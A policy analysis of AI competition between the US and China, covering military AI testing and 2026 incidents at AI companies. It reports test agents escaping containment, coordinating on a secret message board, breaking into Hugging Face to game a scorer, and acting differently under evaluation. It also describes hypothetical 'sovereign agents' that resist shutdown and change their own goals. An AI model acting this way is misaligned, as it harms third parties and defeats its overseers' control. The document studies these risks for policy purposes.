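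Part of the problem predates these decisions. In 2019, RAND found the Pentagon's testing of AI far from adequate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* reports that the department lacks standardized safety benchmarks for AI, a gap that recent cuts did not create. Since 2025, officials have increased the use of AI far faster than the capacity to test it. That leaves a smaller share of military AI properly tested even if the number of tests has not fallen, and it fits Scharre's prediction better than the cuts at DOT&E do.

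### The case for fielding early

Hegseth makes a serious case for speed. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and in a war, people die because of delays too. Troops under drone attack get no protection from a defense that hasn't been approved yet. He also argued that forces learn by using a system, with feedback "within days not years" and updates that come faster than an enemy can adapt. Commercial models change so often that the Pentagon may spend a year testing a model and approve it after its maker has replaced it.

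Some people outside the Pentagon agree with parts of this. Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of old barriers long overdue. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Owen Daniels (2026) thinks the military can learn from companies that release autonomous systems and use customers' experience to improve them. GAO itself has urged the Pentagon to involve testers earlier and to test in short, repeated rounds, which would save time as well as catch faults.

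But a force learns from early fielding only about the faults it notices. The fault in Anduril's drone boats was obvious at once because they did not move. *Off Target* describes a subtler fault in an AI agent that learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went right. Until then, nobody could have told from its behavior that it had learned the wrong goal. Testing under unchanged conditions will miss this kind of fault, and so will months of peacetime use.

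Today's models may also behave better when they detect signs of a test. *Off Target* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, indicated in more than 80 percent of some alignment evaluations that it might be being tested, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. This weakens the case for relying on tests before deployment, which gives Hegseth's argument some support. But it also means someone has to monitor systems closely once they are in use, and Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was even tracking how AI tools affected their users.

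Hegseth's 30-day rule assumes that newer models are better, and he wrote that they were becoming "smarter and more robust every day". Models have become more capable, but their reliability has improved less steadily. *Off Target* notes that OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were more capable than earlier models but especially prone to cheating on their tasks, a fault that later releases reduced. A month may be enough to learn whether a new model is also more reliable, but only if testers and test data are ready before its release.

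Kane and Chaudhry add that testing speeds adoption, because operators work around systems they do not trust. This resembles Scharre's claim that reliable systems win in the long run. GenAI.mil has 1.5 million users, which suggests that people will adopt a chatbot without waiting for an evaluation. The argument is probably stronger for weapons and targeting, where a commander answers for the result. Even there, people may trust a machine too much. In 2003, Patriot air defense batteries in a largely automatic mode shot down two allied aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew, although the Patriot had been tested for decades.

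CNAS's writers are closer to Hegseth's position than Scharre's warnings might suggest. *Off Target* calls the strategy's urgency "appropriate", then argues that as models improve, a lack of trust will limit their military use more than a lack of ability. *Behind the Front Line*, by Josh Wallin and Carlton Haelig, published by CNAS in September 2026, considers near-term opportunities to integrate AI agents across the department. Like Hegseth, Wallin and Haelig assume the military should be adopting this technology now.

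### Testing in the Chinese military

A race to the bottom needs two sides, but there is almost no public evidence about how China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) tests its AI. *Off Target* reports that the PLA has been looking to build language models into its command and intelligence systems. That interest and the drones in the parade are evidence of ambition, but a parade cannot show how often a drone fails or who had the power to hold it back. China has no public counterpart to GAO's audits of weapons testing, so even a large cut in PLA testing could go unnoticed abroad.

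The PLA may be cutting corners, or it may be more cautious than the Pentagon. American officials have no good evidence for assuming the worst, and in the models of racing described earlier, that assumption can be enough to make both sides careless. Chinese officials now have less information about American testing, too. The Pentagon had removed DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the DOT&E website by July 31, 2026, according to Warren's office, contrary to Scharre's advice on openness.

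## How AI companies in the United States and China have behaved

AI companies have disclosed more about failures of their own systems than either the Pentagon or the PLA has. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each reported that models they were testing had broken into real computer systems outside the test. Scanlon and Egan wrote their July essay for CNAS about OpenAI's case, the first to become public, and suggested that competition among companies could make such failures harder to prevent. The disclosures are good evidence that containment and monitoring failed. Blaming a race would also require evidence of a deadline, a shortage of staff or a skipped test, and the incident reports contain little of that.

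### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack by running many copies of them as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with one another, but they set up an unauthorized message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own network, and no person had told them to do any of this.

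Scanlon and Egan wrote that the models attacked Hugging Face "just to cheat on a cybersecurity test". A month later, METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that OpenAI had invited to investigate, reported that the agents could already produce the answers before the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look honestly earned. They gained nothing by this, because the company's scorer never checked how a model had found an answer, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

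OpenAI attributes the behavior partly to training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, and partly to tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93 percent of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198. Agents also adopted goals from one another. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because the company was not its target, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". A few agents refused to take part.

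### What Scanlon and Egan recommend

Scanlon and Egan treat the incident as one example of a common fault. They cite METR's finding that at least one in six of frontier models' successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating. They think alignment still needs new discoveries, which a company cannot get quickly just by hiring more engineers.

They write only that racing "could" discourage this work. Their evidence is the amount that companies are spending, and they do not name a research project that a company dropped or a test that it skipped. Their claim is therefore a reasonable prediction about the industry rather than a finding about what went wrong at OpenAI.

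They make four recommendations:

1. The government should bring AI companies together to plan alignment research. Besides the antitrust guidance described earlier, Scanlon and Egan suggest expanding the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, so that companies can exchange information about misalignment without legal risk.
2. The White House should extend its existing oversight framework, Executive Order 14409, to powerful models that companies use internally. One of the two models in the incident was unreleased, and in early 2026 internal models were about two months ahead of public ones.
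3. Companies should have to report serious incidents, including those that never leave their own systems. A House bill introduced in June 2026, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would create such a duty.
4. Congress should give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main source of expertise on advanced AI, between $59 million and $100 million a year. It gets about $10 million, while its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, gets about $88 million.

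Only the first recommendation, antitrust guidance, deals with racing. It would remove an obstacle for companies that want to cooperate, but it would not give a company a reason to slow down if its competitors refused. The other three would be useful whatever caused the incident. The racing claim lacks evidence, which mandatory reporting could provide if companies had to explain why a safeguard was missing as well as what their models did.

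### From an escape to irreversible loss of control

OpenAI could end the July incident by stopping its tests, but *Sovereign Agents*, the November report Hayum wrote for CNAS with Egan and Caleb Withers, is about agents that nobody could stop. *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a summary by an AI agent that runs a blog, sets out the report's main distinction between two kinds of agent that operate outside human control. A "persistent" agent pursues a fixed goal, while a "sovereign" agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) similarly contrasts agents that go rogue on a task with agents that never stop.

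According to Hermes, the report lists seven capabilities. An agent is minimally sovereign once it can keep its own model and computing power running and can change its own goals. The other five are acquiring resources, spreading agents across many machines, coordinating them, resisting shutdown and improving itself. Together they lead to what the report calls "proliferation with no kill switch". At that stage, shutting down one company's servers would remove only some of the copies.

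By this list, the Hugging Face agents were far from sovereign. They ran on OpenAI's computers and had no way to keep running without them. But they had some of the later capabilities, such as coordinating with one another and stealing credentials. OpenAI also found that some stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access that might help the group, which looks like an early form of changing their goals. In March 2026 Hayum and colleagues told the government that long autonomous operations and interactions between agents were becoming common, and both contributed to the July incident.

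Competition plays no part in the route to loss of control that Hermes describes, and the recommendations in the summary don't directly address competition. They include testing for sovereign agents, reporting incidents, building isolated test sites and kill switches, and forming a public-private group like the one that fought the Conficker computer worm in 2009.

A race could still make the first step more likely, since a developer in a hurry may contain its agents poorly. The report proposes making anyone who releases a sovereign agent liable for the harm. This would help because a careless company would have to pay for damage that now falls mostly on others. It would have less effect on a developer that American courts cannot reach, and once copies had spread widely, the damage might be more than any company could pay.

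### Was haste to blame?

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. The table combines its own account with Axios's.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn what the message board meant |
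| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the message board | On-call staff decided the test did not need to stop |
| July 4–8 | The agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service | The security team repaired and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and, a day later, connected them to Hugging Face |

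A company rushing to finish its tests might have behaved like this, but so might one that did not understand what it was seeing. The June 27 decision is the most suspicious, because the staff knew about the message board and let the test continue. Neither account gives the staff's reasons.

OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans. It ran this software on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the version it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company says it tested with fewer safeguards to learn what the models could do. That is a good reason to switch off a safeguard that makes a model refuse a task, but a monitor that only reads a model's reasoning would not have distorted the results. Monitoring uses computing power, and OpenAI says it is now devoting much more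 to it. The company may therefore have left the monitor off to save computing power, or because of haste or an oversight.

OpenAI does not name a deadline or a rival as a cause. This is only weak evidence that neither played a part, since by late August the Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed the company, and admitting that it had rushed could have hurt the company. The independent investigation does not settle the matter either, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look at July 7 to 13, after the first three chances in the table had arisen, and their report focuses on how the agents behaved. According to The Decoder, METR now wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of serious incidents, including how training and deployment conditions produced a model's motives. To learn whether competition was one of those conditions, the researchers would also need release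 schedules, staffing records and the messages in which managers decided to continue.

Agents have also escaped tests when there was little sign of a race. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, told Axios in *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* that his team saw similar breakouts in 2019. In one, a prototype on a co-founder's home network began scanning other systems after getting past a misconfigured firewall, a mistake people make even when they are not hurried.

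The UK's AI Security Institute is an even better comparison because it is a government body with no product to sell. According to Scientific American, it ran 122 tests on seven models and found 19 actions outside the intended scope, including sending malicious files to real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of their test environments, but it had not intended them to use that access against strangers. Even a tester under no commercial pressure can therefore misjudge what a model will do.

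This makes a failed test weaker evidence that the testers were racing each other. It has less bearing on the models themselves, which the institute did not train. If competition leads developers to tolerate models that cheat, even the most careful outside tester will have to deal with the cheating.

But competition cannot fully explain how the models behaved. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with each other and face the same rivalry with China, yet almost all the out-of-scope actions came from Anthropic's model, and five of the seven models took none. The sample is too small to rank the two companies, since the 19 actions came from only 10 runs.

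### Signs that companies have hurried

More direct evidence of haste predates the incidents. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, down from months. The newspaper linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and keep a competitive edge. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Faster tests are not always worse, but testers cannot automate the search for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

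In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out what safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The conditions included announcing any such change and not meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm. Even with these conditions, the clause made a rival's carelessness a possible reason for OpenAI to take fewer precautions, which is the mechanism Scharre described.

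In late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on major benchmarks, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red". Built In, a technology news site, reports that Altman told employees to drop everything and fix ChatGPT, and that internal memos show OpenAI rushed out GPT-5.2 despite known biases and risks. This is the clearest case of a company speeding up because of a rival. Whether safety suffered is less clear, because a company can release a model sooner by moving engineers from other products, without skipping any tests.

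In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic dangers, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automated summary of press coverage. The summary mentions fears that this would weaken oversight as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. The duties still existed on paper, and the effect depends on whether the new groups can hold back a release as the old team could. The record of the Navy's submarine safety program suggests that this authority matters more than which group the staff belong to.

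### Caution that cost something

OpenAI also slowed down, to its own disadvantage. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. Its framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had publicly done this before. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that the model met the threshold, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

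After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI went further and paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August, and the company reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Altman said that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

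OpenAI was evidently able to wait despite competition, but this is a weaker test than it might seem, because the company acted after a public embarrassment, while state officials were asking for its documents. As early as July, experts had told Fortune (2026) that the models behind the break-in might already have reached the level at which OpenAI's own rules required a pause. One source told Axios for *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that the incident had changed how the labs think about scaling safely. If so, the incident may have done more than the rules to make OpenAI cautious.

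### Competing with Google or with China?

Most of this evidence concerns commercial competition. Scanlon and Egan write about market share, and the code red was a response to Google. The accounts of the July incident do not mention China as a reason for continuing the tests.

The federal government has not always pushed companies to go faster, either. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would delay Astra, and the official whom Axios quoted did not object. In another case in 2026, according to a Carnegie Endowment paper, a federal export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed, which effectively shut the models off for every customer. Fear of foreign rivals can therefore also slow a company down.

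The two kinds of rivalry overlap. The Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models, part of Hegseth's response to the race with America's adversaries, rewards companies that deliver quickly. But it puts more pressure on military testers than on a company's own researchers, because the 30 days start only after the model is public. Chinese developers are also commercial competitors. Kimi, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. An American company can therefore lose a customer to Kimi without any government involvement.

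If companies mainly fear one another, Washington can change the incentives by itself, with rules that apply to all of them. METR's Ajeya Cotra argues for such rules, though for a different reason. In Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she says that better test environments alone are a "losing battle", because agents that want to cheat will be much better at finding holes within six months. She wants minimum standards "enforced uniformly and fairly". In the game described earlier, uniform enforcement lets each side take care without losing to a rival that does not. American rules would cover the competitor that caused the code red, though not Moonshot.

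### Rules and testing in the two countries

American developers mostly set their own safety tests. The framework that slowed Astra belongs to OpenAI, which can rewrite it. Scanlon and Egan wrote in July that there was no government oversight of the capabilities of internal models. That fairly describes the federal government, but states and the European Union have started to fill the gap. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control now appears in California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An IAPS report listed alongside *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes a single standard for reporting the risks of internal models under SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code.

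SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. It does not set a test that a model must pass before release. A company can still move quickly as long as it describes its precautions honestly, although publishing them makes it easier for others to notice when the company weakens them.

China checks models before release. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The rules require content to uphold "core socialist values", so much of the effort goes into keeping chatbots from saying anything politically forbidden. The rules also exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public. They would therefore not have covered a Chinese company running the same tests as OpenAI,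 at least until it released the model.

Evidence on how well Chinese developers test is scarcer and older. In September 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, and the models are more than a year old. The comparison measured resistance to misuse, not whether a model cheats or escapes on its own.

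The two countries look more alike on escapes. Axios reports that Moonshot's agents also broke out of containment, and Hermes mentions a reported case at Alibaba. Much less is public about these cases than about OpenAI's, so it is hard to say whether Chinese containment is worse.

Mistakes are harder to contain when a model's weights are public. When OpenAI found that its agents were attacking other companies, it could stop them and restrict access to the model. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them or stop others from retraining the model to remove its safeguards. That risk is one reason CNAS writers treat advanced Chinese models as a security threat, but an American developer that published its weights would create the same risk.

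## How CNAS combines competing with China and warning about racing

CNAS writers want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, and also warn that rushing to do so could make AI more dangerous. A government could follow both pieces of advice by competing in ways that do not push either side to neglect safety. Scharre proposed such a policy in 2021. CNAS reports from 2026 repeat the warning but add harsher measures against China, including preparations to steal China's AGI. Some of these measures would undercut what Scharre wanted.

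### Scharre's answer in 2021

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre argues that America should try to shape the competition so that states at least keep the risks in mind, rather than "refrain from AI competition." He starts with steps Washington can take alone, including better testing, as well as changes in doctrine, training and the design of human-machine interfaces to keep people in control of combat operations. He also wants Washington to press other governments to do the same, for instance at the UN talks on conventional weapons. Joint measures with rivals come last, though academic experts were already discussing them unofficially.

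Scharre also explains why American officials rarely mentioned the dangers. People trying to get a slow bureaucracy to adopt AI do not want to call the technology immature, and they may fear that engineers will refuse to work with the military. Some senior officials had described safety and ethics as a burden that America's adversaries did not have. Scharre wanted them to see a well-tested system as a better weapon.

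His model is the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created. Its report, more than 700 pages long, made sweeping recommendations for improving American competitiveness and military adoption of AI, and devoted a chapter to autonomous weapons and the risks of AI in war. The commission expected Russia and China to test their systems less rigorously than the United States would, so it urged Washington to warn them that an unsafe system could accidentally escalate a conflict, and to develop testing standards with allies.

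The commission put both aims into one report, which is much easier than pursuing both in government, where officials have to choose between meeting a delivery date and running a test. In January 2026, Hegseth chose speed. Scharre's policy had no safeguard against that choice, because it depended on leaders who already believed that testing was worth the time.

### What the 2026 reports add

The table compares Scharre's article with two CNAS reports from 2026.

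| | *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, 2021 | Remler, *Red Lines*, June 2026 | CNAS, *Superpowers and AGI*, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Militaries field untested AI | Chinese models threaten American security, whether the party directs them or they simply spread | AGI shifts the balance of power, or the push for it leads to war or disaster |
| Measures against China | Keep adopting military AI | Test Chinese models, publish warnings, coordinate with allies | Keep American technology out of Chinese AI, and plan how to stop or steal a Chinese AGI |
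| Measures with China | Openness about testing, codes of conduct | None among the six recommendations | Diplomatic channels with AGI on the agenda |

*Red Lines* is milder than its title suggests. Remler calls Chinese AI a serious and growing threat, but his six recommendations are mostly about finding out what Chinese models can do and telling others. The Department of Commerce would publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each model's release, the Department of Energy would run classified tests, and the State Department would meet a core group of allies every month. These measures extend Scharre's emphasis on testing to Chinese systems, and none of them requires American companies to build anything faster.

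Three days is probably enough to test a frontier model for known dangers, such as help with hacking, but not to find a subtle fault in its goals. Still, speed matters more here than before an American release, because anyone can download an open-weight model while the testers are still working. As of June 2026, Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all late.

*Superpowers and AGI* assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting whether it will arrive. It works through four situations: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close, one has it, and both have it. CNAS warns that a race to AGI could increase the risk of war or disaster. It advises managing the tension between rivalry and coordination rather than choosing "unmanaged competition or unrealistic cooperation".

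Three of its nine recommendations directly address China's progress. Washington should ensure that American resources and technology do not help Chinese AI, hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. Jacob Stokes, deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific Security Program, said at an online event that agencies such as the Defense Department should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, which could include military strikes on Chinese data centers.

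Scharre, who wrote in 2021 about weapons that fail because they are immature, has also turned to AGI. He opens *The AGI Moment*, a report CNAS published on September 21, 2026, by describing general-purpose AI as advancing toward human-level performance, and he admits that what the age of AI means "is not yet clear". A technology that approaches human ability makes both coming second and having an accident more serious, so it strengthens both halves of CNAS's advice.

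Other writers combine the same measures. For example, *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025) proposes export controls and deterrence, faster military adoption of AI, and preparation that includes diplomacy with China, but including these measures in one proposal does not show that they are compatible.

Four arguments could connect competing with China to warning about racing: reliable systems are an advantage in themselves, a lead leaves time for safety, a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one, and a strong competitor can set norms. Scharre states the argument about reliability, and Remler states most of the argument about a Chinese lead. The arguments about time and norms are reconstructions. They fit the CNAS recommendations, but the reasoning isn't stated there.

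### Reliability as an advantage

If Scharre is right that reliable systems win in the long run, a government that wants to win should test its systems more, and it does not have to choose between competing and being careful.

But this gives a country a reason to test only as far as testing benefits itself. If reliability decides the contest, China would weaken itself by neglecting testing, which should please Washington. The commission expected China to neglect testing but wanted to talk it out of doing so, because a faulty Chinese system could start a war that Americans would have to fight. Economists call such harm an externality, and self-interest alone rarely deals with it, so Scharre also needs norms and joint measures.

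The argument also fits weapons better than frontier models. An army that buys an unreliable drone will eventually discover that it is unreliable, but a company can profit from a model that cheats on its tasks for as long as nobody checks the work. Customers who cannot detect the cheating will not pay extra for a model that doesn't cheat.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

If the United States is well ahead, it can stop and test without being overtaken. But in the worked example about leaders and laggards, a lead made a hostile race safer only within a certain range of hostility. Even within that range, a lead helps only if the leader uses the extra time for safety.

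Denying China technology fits better with Scharre's warning than urging American companies to hurry does, because it gives them time they can spend on safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American developers are eight months ahead and that chip controls slow Chinese progress by a quarter. Over the next year, China makes nine months' worth of progress. The Americans could keep their old pace and end the year 11 months ahead, or spend three months on safety and still be eight months ahead. If they had instead gained those three months by working faster, they could spend them on safety only by giving up the extra speed.

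However, American companies may be unable to use the country's lead over China to pause, because their closest competitors are other American companies, as OpenAI's code red over Google showed. A company that paused for three months would probably lose customers to an American competitor before a Chinese one. Companies could use the lead only if a pause bound all the leading companies or if they agreed to pause together. The antitrust guidance that Scanlon and Egan want could help them reach such an agreement.

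The record since 2025 is mixed on whether being ahead leaves time for safety. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026, so a leading company can spend time on safety, at least after a public embarrassment. The Pentagon had the same national lead to draw on, but Hegseth did not conclude that he had time to spare. The department cut about two-thirds of the civilian positions in its testing office and demanded new models within 30 days.

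Remler's report gives another reason not to rely on a lead. He argues that a Chinese system able to run a cyber campaign by itself threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better. Policy based on rankings, he writes, "breeds complacency when the U.S. lead grows" and defeatism when it shrinks. He also describes how Chinese developers train on the outputs of superior American models to reproduce their abilities at a fraction of the cost. Releasing a better American model can therefore shrink the U.S. lead.

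A lead could still be useful against the threat he describes. If American labs learn that a model can find unknown flaws in well-protected software, software companies may have some months to repair those flaws before an open-weight Chinese model can find them too. This is probably the most practical safety benefit of being ahead. It depends on the labs sharing what they find and the software's owners acting on it, but nobody would have to stop developing AI.

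In a November report on preparing for such dangers, CNAS (2025) argues that the Trump administration's preference for innovation over restrictive regulation does not remove the need to assess and prepare for risks, including loss of control. It emphasizes informing policymakers and responding quickly. CNAS is arguing for precautions that a government can take while still racing, which is less demanding than using a lead to slow down.

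### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

Remler writes that the most significant risks of Chinese AI come from the political system that builds and deploys it. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services. The Chinese Communist Party uses AI for censorship and surveillance at home, and cheap Chinese models could make other countries dependent on China. If he is right, it matters a great deal which country leads, even if both countries' engineers are equally careful.

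This is a strong reason to compete over surveillance, espionage and influence, but a weaker reason to race toward AGI. Remler acknowledges that some risks come with any capable system that lacks adequate safeguards. An AI system that nobody controls would not serve the party or the American government. He also reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. That may be an engineering fault, which a company could reduce without changing how China is governed.

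He complains that researchers and regulators have focused almost entirely on American developers, "inflating the risks of technology built under the rule of law". A month after he published this, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The rule of law did not prevent that failure, though it made outsiders more likely to learn about it and state officials more likely to demand documents. His complaint is a better argument for more testing of Chinese models than for less testing of American ones.

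The argument about a Chinese lead also discourages caution. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the more teams fear a rival's success, the fewer precautions they take. Persuading American officials that a Chinese victory would be terrible therefore gives them a reason both to compete and to accept more risk to win. Remler may still be right about the party, but officials who agree with him would need firmer testing rules than those who don't, because they would be more tempted to break them.

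In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei has not fully shown that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is, how long it lasts, and how a small advantage in a frontier model would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter.

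CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* partly answers him by saying that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would have to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, and sometimes that might not work. This makes the case for staying ahead more believable but less urgent. If a lead turns into power slowly, a government has less reason to skip a test to gain a few months.

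### Setting norms from a position of strength

Scharre wrote in 2021 that the United States had done more than any other nation to promote norms for responsible military AI, citing the ethical principles the Pentagon released in 2020. Stokes and Remler later urged Trump to talk to Xi Jinping about military AI. In a summary of their article, CNAS (2026) says such talks could signal American strength while supporting peace. The two governments could agree on steps to prevent accidents without putting unrealistic limits on military innovation. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that other countries tend to follow the country with the best technology.

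China's diplomacy is evidence against that. Remler describes Chinese models as trailing American ones, yet China launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and an action plan in 2025, and its national guidelines set a target of at least 20 international standards. He criticizes these efforts, saying they put state sovereignty at the center and leave terms such as "AI safety" undefined. But in the fall of 2026 CNAS listed an article by him titled "China's AI Diplomacy Is Working". Apparently, a country can gain influence over norms through cheap, widely available models and steady diplomacy, even without the best model.

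American influence also depends on what the Pentagon does. A country that cuts its main testing office and takes down the office's public reports sends the opposite of the costly signals Scharre wanted, however good its AI is. Washington could fix this without a larger lead by restoring staff and publishing reports again.

The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish think tank, doubts that restraint serves both sides. NIPP (2026) argues that China knows it is behind in foundation models and in the hardware to run them, and that it benefits from "slowing everyone else down" while it speeds up. Like Scharre, NIPP treats AI as a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapons. It concludes that agreements to count and cap AI, as countries have done with missiles, rest on a misunderstanding of the competition.

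Scharre does not propose such caps, so this objection only partly applies to him. A shared rule that each side must test a weapon before using it does not freeze the number of weapons or the pace of research. But the side that keeps the rule will lose time if the other only pretends to, and NIPP's suspicion would apply to that risk. Scharre's fallback is that better testing is worth having even if China cheats, which again depends on whether reliability brings benefits soon enough.

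### What chip controls do to China's beliefs

CNAS authors have strongly defended limits on selling advanced chips to China. According to CNAS, Egan and her colleague James Sanders wrote that allowing sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, would threaten a key American advantage over Chinese AI. Denying China the chips could widen the American lead, but it could also convince Beijing that it is in a race it must not lose.

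Scharre's own point about costly signals suggests that this danger is real. Refusing to sell chips costs American companies revenue, so it is a convincing sign that Washington considers AI important to the balance of power. That message would remain even if American officials stopped saying "arms race" in speeches. Because the same chips can train models for hospitals and armies, Washington cannot easily present the controls as aimed only at the military.

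The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* takes the criticism further. It describes a strategy that assumes a decisive race to AGI and therefore calls for maximum speed and for denying China chips. The article compares this to the races for the atomic bomb and for space, and says the strategy misdiagnoses the competition. The criticism fits a government that combines chip denial with maximum acceleration better than one that uses denial to gain time for testing.

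Evidence also suggests that Chinese leaders saw technology as a contest before the chip controls. Remler traces the party's belief that technology is central to great-power competition to at least 1978, and Xi has called technology "the main arena of international competition". The controls could have strengthened this belief but not created it, and loosening them may not weaken it much. After Washington decided to allow H200 sales, China's new Five-Year Plan still put AI first among its "frontier technologies", although planners would have settled many of its priorities well before that decision.

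Controls may change the direction of Chinese AI development more than its urgency. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' interest in other kinds of progress partly to constraints on the industry and partly to Beijing's priorities. As a result, developers could do fewer very large training runs and more work on cheap models that many people can use. That might lower the risk of losing control of a highly capable system. But it could also spread the cheap open-weight models that worry Remler and help China in the competition over adoption, which Scharre considers the more important one for militaries.

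China is also building substitutes for American chips. In February 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5, a model compatible with Huawei's chips that scored just behind leading American models on popular coding benchmarks, according to Remler. If such substitutes become good enough, the United States will have given up sales and hardened Beijing's suspicion for a temporary lead. If they remain scarce or slow, the controls will have made that lead last longer, but how much longer depends on engineering and can't be worked out from a theory of perceptions.

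None of this shows that chip controls make Chinese developers test less. The controls could have that effect if a lab short of computing power uses it for training instead of safety checks. Better evidence would be a Chinese manager or official citing the controls as a reason for dropping a test, as Hegseth cited the race as a reason for removing "blockers".

CNAS's own research suggests a way to reduce the conflict. Its AI security project aims to reduce risks from US–China AI competition, among other dangers, and CNAS describes computing power as a key lever for governing AI. Washington could offer China some chips in return for monitoring or shared safety rules. Beijing would then have a way to end the denial of chips, and the controls would look less like an attempt to hold China down permanently. The nine recommendations in *Superpowers and AGI* do not include such an offer.

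### Preparing to stop or steal a Chinese AGI

The recommendation to hold an exercise on intervention is more defensible than it may sound. An exercise doesn't commit a government to anything, and officials may learn from it that their options are terrible. A government that has thought through a strike in advance may also be less likely to improvise one. RAND already runs similar exercises, such as the Two Moonshots scenario that Predd and colleagues describe in *Infinite Potential*.

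But Chinese officials can read American think tank reports, and they could start hiding their data centers, moving them or preparing strikes of their own without proof that Washington plans to attack the centers. American officials would see a threat in steps that Chinese officials considered defensive, which is Jervis's security dilemma again. The United States would then know less about Chinese AI and have more reason to fear it.

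*Superpowers and AGI* recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. Two governments would need that kind of information to verify a deal, but a government would also need it to decide when and where to strike. China will be reluctant to reveal where its computing power is to a rival that is studying how to destroy it.

CNAS also acknowledges that AGI might arrive gradually or in a way outsiders cannot observe, which is a serious problem for any plan to intervene. American leaders could attack over a false alarm, or wait for a clear sign until China had already succeeded.

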